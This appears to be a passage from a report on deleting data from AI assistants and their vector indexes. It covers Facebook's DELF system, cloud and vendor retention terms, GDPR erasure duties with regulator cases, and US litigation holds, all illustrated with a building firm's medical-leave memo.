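Few operators publish anything from their lists of deletions. The fullest account comes from Facebook. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that carries out deletions for Facebook, Instagram and Facebook's dating service. The system deals with the same difficulty as deletion in AI assistants, though it was not built for them. A photo or an account has dependent records in several databases, and software can delete them all only if somebody has recorded how they are connected.

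### Declaring what to delete together

Facebook's databases store objects, such as users and photos, and edges that connect them, such as "created photo". For each new type of edge, DELF requires the developer to declare what happens to the target object when someone deletes the source object. The examples below apply DELF's three options to the building firm.

| Declaration | What DELF deletes | Example |
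|---|---|---|
| Shallow | The edge only | Deleting the director's account leaves the memo in place |
| Deep | The edge and its target | Deleting the memo deletes its chunks |
| Refcount | The edge, and the target once no source is left | A site plan listed in two folders stays until both are gone |

A cached answer based on both the memo and a staff list needs a deep edge from each. With refcount edges, the answer would remain after the memo was deleted, because the staff list would still exist.

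A misplaced deep edge deletes too much data. In October 2019, Instagram's developers built a sharing feature that reused a deep edge between a discussion thread and its photo. Users who shared someone else's photo could then delete the original by deleting their own thread, and about 17,000 photos were deleted. DELF can block such an edge by checking that the person creating it has the right to delete the target, but Instagram wasn't yet enforcing that check.

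Developers rarely plan for deletion unless required to. Between April and July 2019, when deletion declarations were still optional for some new edges at Instagram, 40 developers created 70 edge types and forgot to specify deletion for 56 of them. Where Facebook required a declaration, an expert reviewed four days of new ones and judged 97.6% correct. Of the eight incorrect declarations, about two a day, five would have deleted too much and three would have left data behind.

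### Finding the mistakes

When a developer defines a new object type, DELF checks that a chain of deep edges leads to that type from something that users can delete or that expires automatically. Developers can exempt a type from deletion, but they must cite a documented privacy or legal decision. In a January 2020 sample of 151 new object types, 62.2% had failed the check at some point during development.

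DELF also looks for patterns in stored data. If an edge and its target always appear at the same time, as when someone uploads a photo, the edge should probably be deep. If many users' edges lead to one photo, as likes do, the edges should probably be shallow. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues tested these rules on 4,000 edge types, treating the developers' declarations as correct. The rules classified 74.8% of the edge types correctly, and 95.0% of the classifications they produced were correct.

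The rules found only 60.7% of deep edges. That figure matters more for erasure, because a deep edge declared as shallow can leave data behind. Some of the misses are harmless, since another deep edge may delete the same object. In January 2020, the rules flagged 91 suspicious declarations, and Facebook's privacy team confirmed that 66 were mistakes that would have left data undeleted.

DELF scans samples of stored data for identifiers of objects that no longer exist. Between May 2018 and April 2019, it found 3,266 cases in which developers had not handled the deletion of an edge. In one case, Facebook had kept the list of recently viewed pages each time a page administrator deleted an account.

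In an assistant's index, such a scan could find a leftover chunk that carries the memo's identifier, but it would miss the note "Pike on leave from 1 June" if the note lacks that identifier. DELF also works only with databases that can delete individual records, which excludes the large log stores where users' questions to an assistant often end up. For these stores, Cohn-Gordon and colleagues list short retention, anonymisation and separate encryption keys as alternatives.

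### How long Facebook's deletions took

DELF immediately removes the top object, such as an account, and deletes everything connected to it in the background. Until that finishes, Facebook's apps have to check that the account still exists before they show its photos. A separate tracking system records each start, error and restart. It restarts jobs that the servers have dropped and reports stalled ones to engineers. After they fix the cause, the deletion resumes.

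Facebook finished about 12 billion deletions on 31 July 2019, 35% of them within 31 seconds and 86% within 45 seconds. The paper gives the share that finished within 90 days, Facebook's own limit, as 99.99999% in the text and 99.999998% in a chart. The first figure implies about 1,200 late deletions and the second about 240. A bug in custom code and a change to a database's delete command left one account deletion stuck for 45 days, but it finished within 52 days.

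These figures exclude any deletion that never finished, because the sample contains only those that completed on that day. They also wouldn't reveal a missing declaration, since DELF counts a deletion as complete once it has followed every declared edge. The figures are good evidence that DELF carries out its instructions quickly, but they don't measure how often deletion removes all of a user's data.

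Cohn-Gordon and colleagues also estimate that up to 14% of deletions might never have completed if each developer had handled them alone. The 14% is the share of deletions that needed more than one run, and developers working alone would presumably have retried some of those.

DELF saves each deleted item in an encrypted restoration log so that engineers can reverse a mistake. In 2018, before engineers could restore data from such logs, a bug deleted hundreds of millions of videos. More than ten teams needed 70 days to recover what they could from backups. In April 2019, a faulty clean-up deleted about 100 million records of users' devices, and two engineers restored them from the logs in 12 hours.

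Being able to undo a deletion means keeping the data longer. Facebook keeps each log entry and each backup for 90 days. If a deletion takes the full 90 days, the last copies can remain for 180 days after the user's request.

### Google Cloud's timetable

Google allows the same 180 days in *Data deletion on Google Cloud*, last updated in May 2024. The page covers Google's cloud databases, some of which can also store embeddings.

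| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer deletes a resource, a project or an account | Starts the clock |
| Soft deletion | Google marks the data and may allow time for recovery | Marked within 24 hours as a goal; recovery for up to 30 days |
| Removal from active systems | Google frees the space, and new data overwrites it | Generally about two months after the request |
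| Expiry of backups | Google retires the snapshots that contain the data | Within 180 days of the request |

Google commits only to the 180 days. It describes the 24 hours as a goal and the two months as typical. Two months is enough time for two major rounds of garbage collection, which reclaims the space used by deleted data. In Cloud Storage, Google also uses cryptographic erasure, which can take effect before new data overwrites the old.

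When a backup is retired, its space is marked as free, but the data stays there until a newer backup overwrites it. The page doesn't make clear whether the 180 days include this overwriting. Google does encrypt all stored customer data.

If the building firm kept its index in one of these databases, it could not safely promise to erase the memo from storage in less than 180 days unless it held the keys itself. Google's deletion period also starts when the firm issues the delete command. If the connector detects deletions only once a week, the firm has to allow 187 days from when the head of personnel deletes the file.

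### The written terms

Customers of AI assistants can usually rely only on written terms. For chats and files, these include OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for businesses. Google publishes retention settings for Gemini in Workspace, its office software.

Terms for indexed data are rarer. Mistral AI's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a Connector?* covers the company's assistant, Le Chat. Notion, a workspace app with a built-in assistant, sets a limit for embeddings. Pinecone, which rents out vector databases, describes a soft deletion after each request. In *More information on Pinecone's Data Retention policies?*, a customer, brett.hanulak, quotes the company's Trust Center as saying customers can delete data "at will" and asks for a more formal statement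 to show clients.

| Company and data | Written limit | Exceptions and conditions | Proof offered with the term | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT chats | Hidden immediately; permanent deletion within 30 days | De-identified data; security and legal duties | None | Undated |
| OpenAI, project files | Within 30 days of deleting the file or project | Security and legal duties | None | Undated |
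| Anthropic, Claude chats | Hidden immediately; storage within 30 days | Flagged chats 2 years, their safety scores 7; feedback 5 years; legal duties | None | Undated |
| Anthropic, text sent through the API | Automatic, within 30 days of receipt or generation | As above; services with longer storage; separate agreements | None | Undated |
| Google, Gemini chats in Workspace | Automatic after 3, 18 or 36 months; 18 by default | The administrator chooses | None | Undated |
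| Mistral AI, connector index | "Scheduled" for deletion, with no deadline | Only if an administrator disconnects it | None | Undated; over six months old |
| Notion, embeddings | Within 60 days of deleting the page | Users can restore the page for 30 days | General security audit | Undated |
| Google, cloud databases | About two months; 180 days with backups | Recovery period of up to 30 days | None | May 2024 |
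| Pinecone, stored vectors | No deadline in the quoted Trust Center wording | None in that wording | Log of users' actions, on some plans | Undated |

OpenAI's and Mistral's help pages show only how long ago someone edited them, such as "15 days ago". A customer who may later need to prove what a company promised should save a dated copy.

OpenAI retired administrator-managed sync for ChatGPT connectors on 16 October 2026 and now directs customers to live access to Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Microsoft's criticism of ChatGPT's synced permissions is therefore out of date. The notes don't cover what happened to the content OpenAI had already indexed, so organisations that used sync should ask OpenAI for written confirmation that it has been deleted.

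Even when an assistant accesses an app's data live, copies remain in conversations. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, disconnecting an app stops future access but does not delete any conversation that used the app's data.

### What the wording leaves open

OpenAI states that deleted chats are permanently gone within 30 days, subject to exceptions. Elsewhere, its retention page describes a deleted chat as "scheduled for permanent deletion" within 30 days, which on its own could be read strictly to mean that only the scheduling has to happen by then.

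In its *Data retention policy*, Notion promises that once a customer disconnects Slack, a workplace chat service, Slack content will become unsearchable and Notion "will begin deleting" the stored data. It gives no deadline for erasing that data.

A deadline can also have an unclear start. Notion's 60-day deadline for deleting embeddings starts when the page is deleted, but users can restore a page for 30 days. The embeddings are gone by day 60 if Notion counts from when the user first deletes the page, but they can remain until day 90 if it counts from the end of the recovery period.

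OpenAI's exception for chats that it has "de-identified and disassociated" from an account is hard to assess without a definition. Removing the director's name and account number from a chat would still leave Joan Pike's name and operation in the text. Anthropic is more specific about training. If a consumer has allowed Anthropic to train on a chat and then deletes it, the company won't use the chat in future training, but the data stays in models that it has already trained or begun to train.

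The phrase "our systems" doesn't by itself include subcontractors. Notion says that most of the model companies it uses keep no Enterprise customer data after answering a request, but that they may keep data from customers on other plans for up to 30 days.

Exceptions for legal duties can suspend a deletion deadline for many people at once, as when a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

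### Testing one promise against the copies

Suppose the head of personnel uploads the memo to a shared ChatGPT project in the firm's business workspace and deletes the file after the director asks a question about it. OpenAI promises to delete "the associated data" within 30 days. The table compares that promise with the places where copies can be stored.

| Copy | Covered by the 30 days? | Reason |
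|---|---|---|
| Original in the firm's file store | No | It is in the firm's own system |
| File in the project | Yes | The terms name it |
| Extracted text, chunks, embeddings and index links | Probably | They are "associated data" in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI doesn't list them |
| Summaries and extracted facts | Unclear | The terms don't mention derived text |
| Response cache | Unclear | The terms don't mention caches |
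| Passages used in the director's chat | No | They last as long as the conversation |
| Copy saved separately in ChatGPT's file library | No | Someone has to delete it there |
| Assistant memory | No | It needs a separate deletion |
| Logs | Unclear | The security exception may apply, and the firm may have exported some |
| Test sets and superseded indexes | Unclear | The terms don't mention them |
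| Backups | Unclear | OpenAI gives a backup limit only for library files |
| Model weights | Normally not affected | OpenAI doesn't train on business content by default |

The uploaded file is the only thing the promise clearly covers. OpenAI may well delete the chunks and embeddings too, since they have little use without the file. But the firm couldn't point to a sentence that requires OpenAI to do so.

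The director's chat is the most obvious gap. OpenAI states that file content brought into a conversation stays accessible there for as long as the conversation exists. The head of personnel has to get the director to delete the chat or wait for the firm's retention period to end. According to Slack's app directory, that period is at least 90 days for a ChatGPT workspace. If the director asked the question on the day of the deletion, the text could remain for 120 days, made up of those 90 and the 30 more that OpenAI allows itself.

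If the firm keeps chats indefinitely, removing the director from the workspace wouldn't delete the director's chats, because OpenAI keeps a removed member's chats and restores them if the person returns.

The limit for library files is also ambiguous. OpenAI's backups may hold a deleted file for "up to 30 additional days". The last copy expires by day 30 if these days start when the file becomes inactive, or by day 60 if they follow the ordinary 30 days. An operator who relies on this term should plan for 60 days.

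### What auditors check

Written terms set out what a company owes a customer, and a regulator or court can enforce them. But they are weak evidence of what happens to a particular file. For example, OpenAI's description of its delete command didn't match what customers reported on its forum.

Independent auditors could supply better evidence. Many suppliers offer a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Every such report covers security, but the criteria for disposing of data belong to the optional confidentiality and privacy categories, so a customer should check whether the supplier included those categories. The report also describes the auditor's tests, which may have involved reading a deletion policy or following actual deletions.

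Notion includes its assistant in its SOC 2 Type 2 report and requires the same kind of audit of its vector database, currently Turbopuffer. Notion's public page doesn't indicate whether an auditor tested the 60-day limit for embeddings. A third-party copy of another Notion help page, *Enterprise Search security & privacy practices*, promises an "audit trail" confirming deletions. The current official page doesn't include that promise, so customers shouldn't count on getting an audit trail.

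Customers may read an operator's audit report and still not know how long deleted data is kept. In *If I delete vectors from Pinecone, how long are they retained*, a customer who had read Pinecone's SOC 2 report thought that deleted vectors stayed in backups and asked for how long. The public reply gave no period and moved the discussion to e-mail.

Pinecone offers logs of user and program actions to customers who have its Enterprise plan or its add-on for health data. The logs can show that someone deleted an index, but not that the vectors are gone from storage. The listed event types cover organisations, projects and indexes, with no separate type for single records, so the firm should test whether deleting the memo's five chunks creates a log entry.

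No assistant company appears to have published an audit that followed deleted documents through its embeddings, caches and backups. To let outsiders check more, Cohn-Gordon and colleagues suggest that a company could show which items its system deletes and when, let security researchers build test cases in which data might stay behind, and pay them for each failure they find.

An auditor with inside access could go further by searching every store for a random sample of the items listed as deleted. If 300 sampled deletions left nothing behind, the failure rate would probably be below 1%, by the 3/n rule. The auditor would first need a complete list of the stores, and DELF's scans found thousands of omissions in Facebook's records of what to delete.

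## What regulators have found about erasure

Unlike customers and outside researchers, data protection authorities can order a company to explain how it deletes data, inspect its systems and fine it for breaking the law. In the EU they enforce the GDPR and coordinate their work through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the register of cross-border cases holds more than 500 final decisions on erasure, more than on any other topic.

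Authorities often act on complaints, and people complain about what they can see, such as an advert or an unanswered e-mail. Nobody outside a company can see a vector left in an index file. Ireland's authority also settled most of its complaints amicably, and a settlement usually produces no public finding about how a deletion worked. Published decisions therefore probably omit many of the failures found in storage experiments.

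### When the GDPR requires erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lists six grounds for erasure, and a person needs only one of them. The table applies each ground to the memo about Joan Pike's operation.

| Ground | Would it apply to the memo? |
|---|---|
| The data is no longer necessary for its purpose | Probably, once Pike is back at work |
| The person withdraws consent and no other legal basis exists | Only if the firm relied on her consent |
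| The person successfully objects, or objects to direct marketing | Possibly, if the firm relied on its own legitimate interests |
| The processing is unlawful | If the firm had no legal basis for recording the operation or for indexing it |
| Another law requires erasure | If such a law covers personnel files |
| An online service collected the data from a child, based on consent | No |

The firm can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving, research or statistics, or legal claims. Each exception covers only the data needed for its purpose. Tax law may require the firm to keep the dates of Pike's leave, for example, but probably not the reason for it. The firm would then have to remove the mention of the operation from the memo, split the edited text into new chunks and compute new embeddings, because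 the old embeddings still represent the old text.

The GDPR requires the firm to erase the data "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. The better-known one-month limit, which the firm can sometimes extend by two months, is for telling Pike what it has done about her request. A firm that replies after three weeks has met that limit even if its backups last six months. It is unsettled whether the remaining copies amount to undue delay, and the EDPB is considering guidance on this.

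A firm also has to delete personal data without being asked, because the principle of storage limitation forbids keeping it for longer than its purpose requires. The memo's purpose is to arrange cover at the harbour site, and that purpose ends soon after Pike returns. Every copy in the assistant needs a deletion date that fits this purpose, including the copy in the director's chat history, whose retention period someone probably chose without the memo in mind. One organisation told its regulator that it applied its longest retention period to everything because it couldn't tell which period belonged to which use. Others keep a "data deletion matrix", which lists each type of data with its legal basis and retention period. For an index, the matrix would also need to list where copies are stored.

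A firm that erases data may also have to notify others who hold it. Article 19 requires the firm to tell each recipient about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the firm has published the data, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data that the person wants links and copies removed. For example, if an organisation had put staff records in a public GitHub repository and an employee asked for erasure, making the repository private would not be enough. The organisation would probably also have to ask search engines to drop their copies.

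### Whether an embedding is personal data

These duties apply only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. An embedding contains no names, so a company might argue that the vectors left after a deletion fall outside the law. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the holder or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost and time involved.

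The EU's highest court considered a similar argument about coded data in September 2025. After the failure of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so that identifying who wrote them would require separate information. Several of the people affected complained that the SRB hadn't told them about Deloitte.

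According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for everyone. If a recipient of comments collected by the Single Resolution Board (SRB) has no realistic way to identify the commenters, the comments may not be personal data in that recipient's hands. The SRB still had a duty to inform the commenters. Because that duty is part of the SRB's relationship with them, the court assessed identifiability from the SRB's position when it collected the comments. A case note in the Global Privacy Law Review, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, interprets the judgment as explicit confirmation of a "relative" approach, in which whether data is personal depends on who holds it.

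The judgment concerned written comments, under a regulation for EU institutions that defines personal data as the GDPR does. Applied by analogy, its reasoning suggests these answers for the memo's embeddings:

| Who holds the embeddings | What else they have | Is Joan Pike identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| The building firm | The text and the records that link it to each embedding | Yes |
| A hosting company that also stores the text | Readable chunks, titles and ACLs | Yes |
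| A hosting company that stores only embeddings | No text and no access to the embedding model | Perhaps not |
| An intruder with the index files | Access to the embedding model | Probably from some chunks, since inversion can recover names |

The third row helps the building firm less than it might seem. Pike's right to erasure is also part of her relationship with the firm, so the firm would probably have to get the embeddings deleted even if they were anonymous to the hosting company. This conclusion goes further than the judgment, which dealt with the duty to inform.

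The hardest case is a soft-deleted vector whose text the firm has erased. The firm can no longer easily link the vector to Pike, but it still has the embedding model and could try to recover the sentence. The privacy group noyb (2026) reports that in March 2026 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, applied a standard under which data counts as anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is "insignificant" because identification is impracticable. An operator would struggle to show this for embeddings of ordinary text about named people.

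Official guidance on these questions is unfinished. The EDPB published guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025, before the SRB judgment, and held an event that December on reconciling the two, according to PPC Land's *France's top court upholds Criteo's €40M GDPR fine* (2026). In February 2026, the EDPB was still working on its anonymisation guidelines.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a relative definition of personal data to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under this definition, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. noyb objects that this would narrow the law and make its scope depend on each company's circumstances. The change would matter most to hosting companies that hold only the embeddings. The embeddings would remain personal data for the building firm, because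 it has the text and the linking records.

### The German guidance on vector databases

Germany's data protection authorities, acting jointly as the Datenschutzkonferenz, assess the vector database as a whole. In the system they examine, one organisation runs everything on its own machines, and the database stores chunks of text together with their embeddings. The authorities therefore don't have to decide whether an embedding alone is personal data. They require a legal basis for embedding and storing documents that contain personal data, and they ask operators to check whether the embedding still serves the purpose for which they collected the data.

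The building firm recorded Pike's operation to arrange her leave, and that purpose may not justify making the record searchable. The authorities also advise firms to remove or anonymise personal data the assistant doesn't need, and to do so before cutting documents into chunks. If the firm follows this advice, "Joan Pike is away for a back operation" never enters the index, and the firm has much less to delete later.

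The authorities conclude that operators can use their usual routines for deleting records at the end of a retention period on both the vector database and the reference documents, because individual database entries can be deleted. The guidance describes deletion as removing the entries from the database and the data from the documents. This achieves search exclusion but doesn't deal with vectors that stay in an index file after a completed delete, as they did in the ChromaDB test. The guidance also doesn't mention backups or caches.

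Operators should restrict access to parts of the vector database as well as to the documents. They can control which users receive a fact stored in a database, but not one that a language model has learned. For this reason, the authorities accept that a RAG system may process even health data and criminal records if the operator meets the other legal requirements and doesn't train the model on this data.

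They add a condition that an ordinary ACL doesn't express. Employees who use the assistant for different purposes need different roles, and each must have the right one before asking a question. The head of personnel may need to know about Pike's operation to arrange sick pay, but not to decide on promotions. The set of documents a user may read, Readable(u), would become Readable(u, p), where p is the purpose of the question. The index would have to store permitted purposes as well as permitted readers, and a change of purpose would work like a revocation.

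People's rights cover any personal data in the question, the answer, the reference documents and the vector database. If Pike asks what the assistant holds about her, the firm has to look in all four. A cached answer or a saved chat is a stored copy of an answer, so the same rights presumably apply to it. Searching for her name wouldn't find everything, because a note that "the harbour site manager is away until August" is also about her.

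The authorities expect that operators can generally meet requests for access, correction and deletion in these places, but they consider the problem of meeting such requests in language models largely unsolved. The Datenschutzkonferenz (2025) was more cautious about the system as a whole, acknowledging that upholding people's rights throughout it remains challenging. Its guidance is advice to operators and doesn't decide any case.

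### What 764 organisations reported

The EDPB's survey covers erasure in general. During 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests. Nine opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 started by collecting facts. Of the 764 organisations that answered the authorities' common questionnaire, 431 were public, 325 were private and eight were hard to classify.

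Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it "high". Seventeen raised concerns about missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed procedures for handling requests. Some organisations had trouble finding all the data that a request covered. One organisation believed that personal data in e-mails was out of scope by default, a view that would leave Pike's message to payroll in place. Others treated closing a user's account as erasure, although they kept the account's data in their internal systems.

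The survey can't show what share of European organisations delete data properly. Each authority chose whom to ask. Denmark's picked online casinos, while Estonia's and Greece's picked retailers with loyalty programmes. Together the authorities contacted 7,943 organisations, and about one in ten replied. In four of the countries where the most organisations were contacted, between 0.6% and 14% replied. The EDPB suggests that some organisations didn't reply because they had no procedure or feared an investigation, so the replies may make practice look better than it is.

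Most of those who replied had received no erasure request in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Their answers therefore often describe procedures they had rarely used.

The headline results also count authorities, so one with three replies has the same weight as one with 155. An organisation can report only what it knows, so if the building firm were unaware that its index keeps soft-deleted vectors, it could honestly answer that it deletes everything. Some authorities also asked for internal documents, but these would mention the vectors only if someone had looked for them.

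### Backups that nobody edits

Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. The seven German authorities submitted one joint report and Austria's authority supplied only figures, so "half" probably means about a dozen national reports. Many organisations excluded backups from erasure by default and gave no justification. Some waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one, and others relied on a fixed retention period.

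The EDPB accepts that editing a backup isn't always advisable. A backup protects data against events such as a ransomware attack, and changing parts of it can damage the rest. But an organisation that doesn't edit its backups should keep track of erasure requests and, as far as possible, apply them again to any system it restores.

Suppose the building firm backs up its index on 1 June, erases the memo on 10 June and restores the backup on 20 June. The memo's five chunks are back in the index. The EDPB doesn't prescribe a method for removing them, but the firm could proceed as follows:

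1. It records each erased document's identifier and the date in a list, and stores the list separately from the systems it backs up.
2. After restoring a backup made at time t, it takes from the list the set E of all documents erased after t.
3. It removes the lineage closure Cl(E), which includes these documents' chunks and everything the assistant derived from them.
4. It lets people use the assistant again.

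The separate storage matters because, if the firm kept the list in the same database as the index, the restore would bring back the list as it stood on 1 June, without the entry for the memo. Each entry has to last at least as long as the oldest backup that contains the document. The memo's entry should also hold an identifier instead of the title, because the title mentions the medical leave.

This approach limits what happens after a restore, but the data stays in the backup until the backup expires. One authority examined a practice of removing data from backups incrementally over long periods and found it difficult to conclude that this met the "undue delay" rule. An operator that relies on expiry therefore needs a fixed, fairly short retention period that it can justify.

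The EDPB also mentions, as a good practice, organisations that replace personal data with random characters to avoid disturbing a backup's structure. In a search index, the operator would have to overwrite the embedding too.

### Masked names and a telephone number

Several authorities found organisations that claimed to have anonymised data but had only masked part of it or replaced names with codes. Some of these organisations wanted to keep the records for statistics. The EDPB does not accept such masking as a substitute for deletion. An organisation's size was a poor guide to its methods, since some medium-sized ones used strong anonymisation and some large ones used weak masking.

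A Danish case shows how this mistake can arise from the design of a database. Taxa 4x35, a taxi company, removed customers' names from its booking records after two years but kept their telephone numbers, which its database used as the key to link records, for another three. In March 2019, Denmark's data protection authority found that the numbers still linked almost nine million journeys to the people who had booked them. It recommended a fine of 1.2 million kroner, though Danish courts decide on such fines. The authority did not accept that a company could keep data longer because its system made deletion difficult.

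An index also contains keys that can link a pseudonym back to a person. If the firm changed "Joan Pike" to "employee 17" in the memo's chunks, the source identifier would still lead to the original file while that file existed, and the copied title might still contain her name. Even without these, readers could identify her because only one person runs the harbour site. The firm would also have to replace the old embedding.

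### Adverts that stopped and data that stayed

Fines for erasure failures vary widely. The GDPR allows up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Among the examples in the EDPB survey, the Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests. The Finnish authority fined a parking company €75,000, partly for keeping data it no longer needed, and a court reduced the fine to €70,000. The Maltese authority ordered an insurer to erase the details of someone who had only asked for a quotation.

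In June 2023, the French regulator CNIL fined Criteo €40 million. Criteo is a French advertising company that uses cookies to track people's browsing and show them personalised adverts. According to CNIL's press release, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Personalised advertising* (2023), when someone withdrew consent or asked for erasure, Criteo stopped showing them personalised adverts but did not delete the identifier it had assigned to them or the browsing events linked to it.

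CNIL's €40 million fine against Criteo covered all five breaches listed in the EDPB's *Personalised advertising* (2023), including a lack of proof that people had consented, so it doesn't show how seriously CNIL took the erasure failure alone. In *CNIL fines adtech company Criteo €40 million*, the law firm Bird & Bird puts the fine at about 2% of Criteo's worldwide turnover.

Criteo appealed, and the Conseil d'État upheld the whole fine on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land, Criteo had continued to use the retained data to improve its targeting algorithms, and the court found that Criteo could have deleted the data. The court held that a company can't keep and reuse data collected on the basis of consent after the person withdraws that consent.

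A company can sometimes keep some of a person's data after an erasure request. CNIL left room for Criteo to do this for another purpose, provided that it had a legal basis and justified keeping the data for each request. Bird & Bird explains that Criteo couldn't cite its legitimate interests to keep using the data because it couldn't show that the users had validly consented in the first place. The building firm probably never relied on Pike's consent to write the memo, so she would need another ground for erasure, most likely that the firm no longer needs the memo.

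Criteo also argued that its identifiers were not personal data, since it had no key connecting them with names. The court concluded that at least some of the people were identifiable with reasonable effort from the other data Criteo held about each identifier, such as IP addresses, locations, purchases and websites visited. In comments quoted by PPC Land, Peter Craddock, a technology lawyer, criticised this reasoning because the court had found only "at least some" people identifiable, yet upheld a fine whose size depended partly on all 370 million identifiers.

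Craddock suggested that regulators test a random sample instead. The same method could help with embeddings. An authority could try to invert 1,000 randomly chosen vectors from an index and estimate, to within about three percentage points, the share that reveals a person. A low share would show only that the inversion tool it used had recovered little, since a better one might recover more.

CNIL's findings on access requests also apply to erasure, because a company can't erase data it doesn't know to look for. Criteo kept its data in six tables but gave people information from only three. CNIL found that two of the other three also contained personal data, which Criteo could combine with the rest through the identifier. The building firm would make a similar mistake if it searched its file store for Pike's data but overlooked the chunk table and saved chats.

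### Transcripts that outlived the recordings

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa records what people say to it and converts the recordings into transcripts, which are derived copies of the data. In May 2023, the US Justice Department filed a complaint against Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission. It alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's data, the company failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases.

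Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and accept an order barring it from creating or improving data products with voice data that customers had asked it to delete. Because Amazon settled, no court ruled on the disputed facts. The case also applied US law, so it isn't a precedent for the GDPR. Deleting a memo but leaving its chunks readable in an assistant's index is much like deleting a recording but leaving its transcript.

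### Soft deletes and derived copies

Regulators have often prioritized issues other than erasure. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists cookies, employee monitoring and data security as the main subjects of its 83 sanctions in 2025. The Criteo, Taxa 4x35 and Amazon cases did not involve vector indexes, so applying them to an index is an inference.

A permanent soft delete looks hard to defend as erasure. Like Criteo's practice, it changes what people see but leaves the data in place. Storing personal data counts as processing under the GDPR, even if the operator no longer uses the vector for anything. In some indexes, searches also still compute distances to soft-deleted vectors.

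A temporary soft delete, by contrast, resembles a separate GDPR measure called restriction of processing, which the regulation defines as marking stored data to limit its future use. The EDPB suggests restriction while an organisation examines an erasure request. The building firm could therefore hide the memo from search on the day Pike asks, decide within the month whether an exception applies, and then remove the data. It would need a deadline for the removal, because a clean-up job that runs only after enough deletions accumulate would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to erase data "without undue delay".

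Regulators are unlikely to accept technical difficulty as a reason for taking longer to erase data. The Danish authority rejected that argument from Taxa 4x35, and the German authorities regard database entries as easy to find and delete.

An erasure request is about a person rather than a document, so the operator has to check whether the text of each derived copy still concerns an identifiable person. Let P be everything the firm stores about Joan Pike. P overlaps with the memo's lineage closure Cl({m}), but neither set contains the other. The e-mail to payroll is in P but not in Cl({m}). A note about crane hire that the assistant wrote with the memo in its context is in Cl({m}) but contains nothing about Pike, so the GDPR wouldn't require the firm to delete it.

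A lineage record is still useful, because the firm can use it to find candidates for deletion that a search for Pike's name would miss, such as a profile entry that doesn't name her. But the firm also has to search for her name, role and employee number, and someone has to judge the doubtful results. If an answer mentions both Pike and Kerr, the firm may be able to remove Pike's details and keep the rest.

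The Criteo and Alexa cases both involved reusing data to improve products. An operator might likewise keep the director's question and the retrieved chunks in a test set, to check whether a new embedding model finds the right passages. If the firm has to erase Pike's data, it should also remove this example or replace her details with invented ones.

Finally, the EDPB recommends that organisations verify an erasure and be able to demonstrate it. Some already use software that records each deletion automatically. Such a record can be wrong if nobody checks that the data is gone, since a service can falsely report a deletion, as OpenAI's did when it replied "deleted: true". The building firm should therefore search for the memo itself and record the result along with the supplier's confirmation.

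## Legal holds and the duty to keep what users deleted

If Martin Kerr sued the building firm over his pay as Joan Pike's stand-in, the firm would have to keep the memo as evidence, even if Pike had asked the firm to erase it. A lawsuit can prevent deletion even for people who aren't part of it. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence.

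### When the duty begins

In US civil litigation, the duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone files a lawsuit. In *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001), the federal appeals court for New York held that the duty arises when a party knows evidence is relevant to litigation, or should know it may be relevant to a future case. *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003) added that the party must then suspend routine deletion and start a "litigation hold". If the firm were in New York and Kerr's lawyer threatened to sue on 3 September, the duty would begin that day at the latest, even if Kerr didn't sue until November.

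Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a court may do if a party loses electronic material that it should have preserved. The rule applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps and nothing can restore or replace the material.

| What the court finds | What it may do under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The party took reasonable steps, or another source can replace the material | Nothing |
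| The loss harmed the other side's case | Order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm |
| The party intended to deprive the other side of the material | Presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment |

The condition about replacement affects embeddings and cached answers differently. The firm can recompute a lost embedding if it still has the text and the embedding model, but it can't reliably recreate a lost cached answer because the model might word it differently the second time. Rule 37(b) separately covers parties that disobey a court order, and New York courts have applied it to negligent as well as deliberate conduct.

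In Europe, the GDPR limits erasure for the same reason, letting a firm keep data that it needs for legal claims. A person who needs the data for a claim can also demand that the firm restrict processing of the data instead of deleting it, so Kerr could ask the firm to keep the records of his hours at the harbour site. The firm may store restricted data but may otherwise use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for an important public interest. A recital to the GDPR suggests moving such data to another system or making it unavailable to users, and a hold in an index should do much the same.

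A US court order doesn't automatically override the GDPR. The exception for legal obligations covers duties under EU law or the law of an EU member state, so a European firm facing a US order would probably have to rely on the exception for legal claims and justify what it kept.

### The order to keep deleted chats

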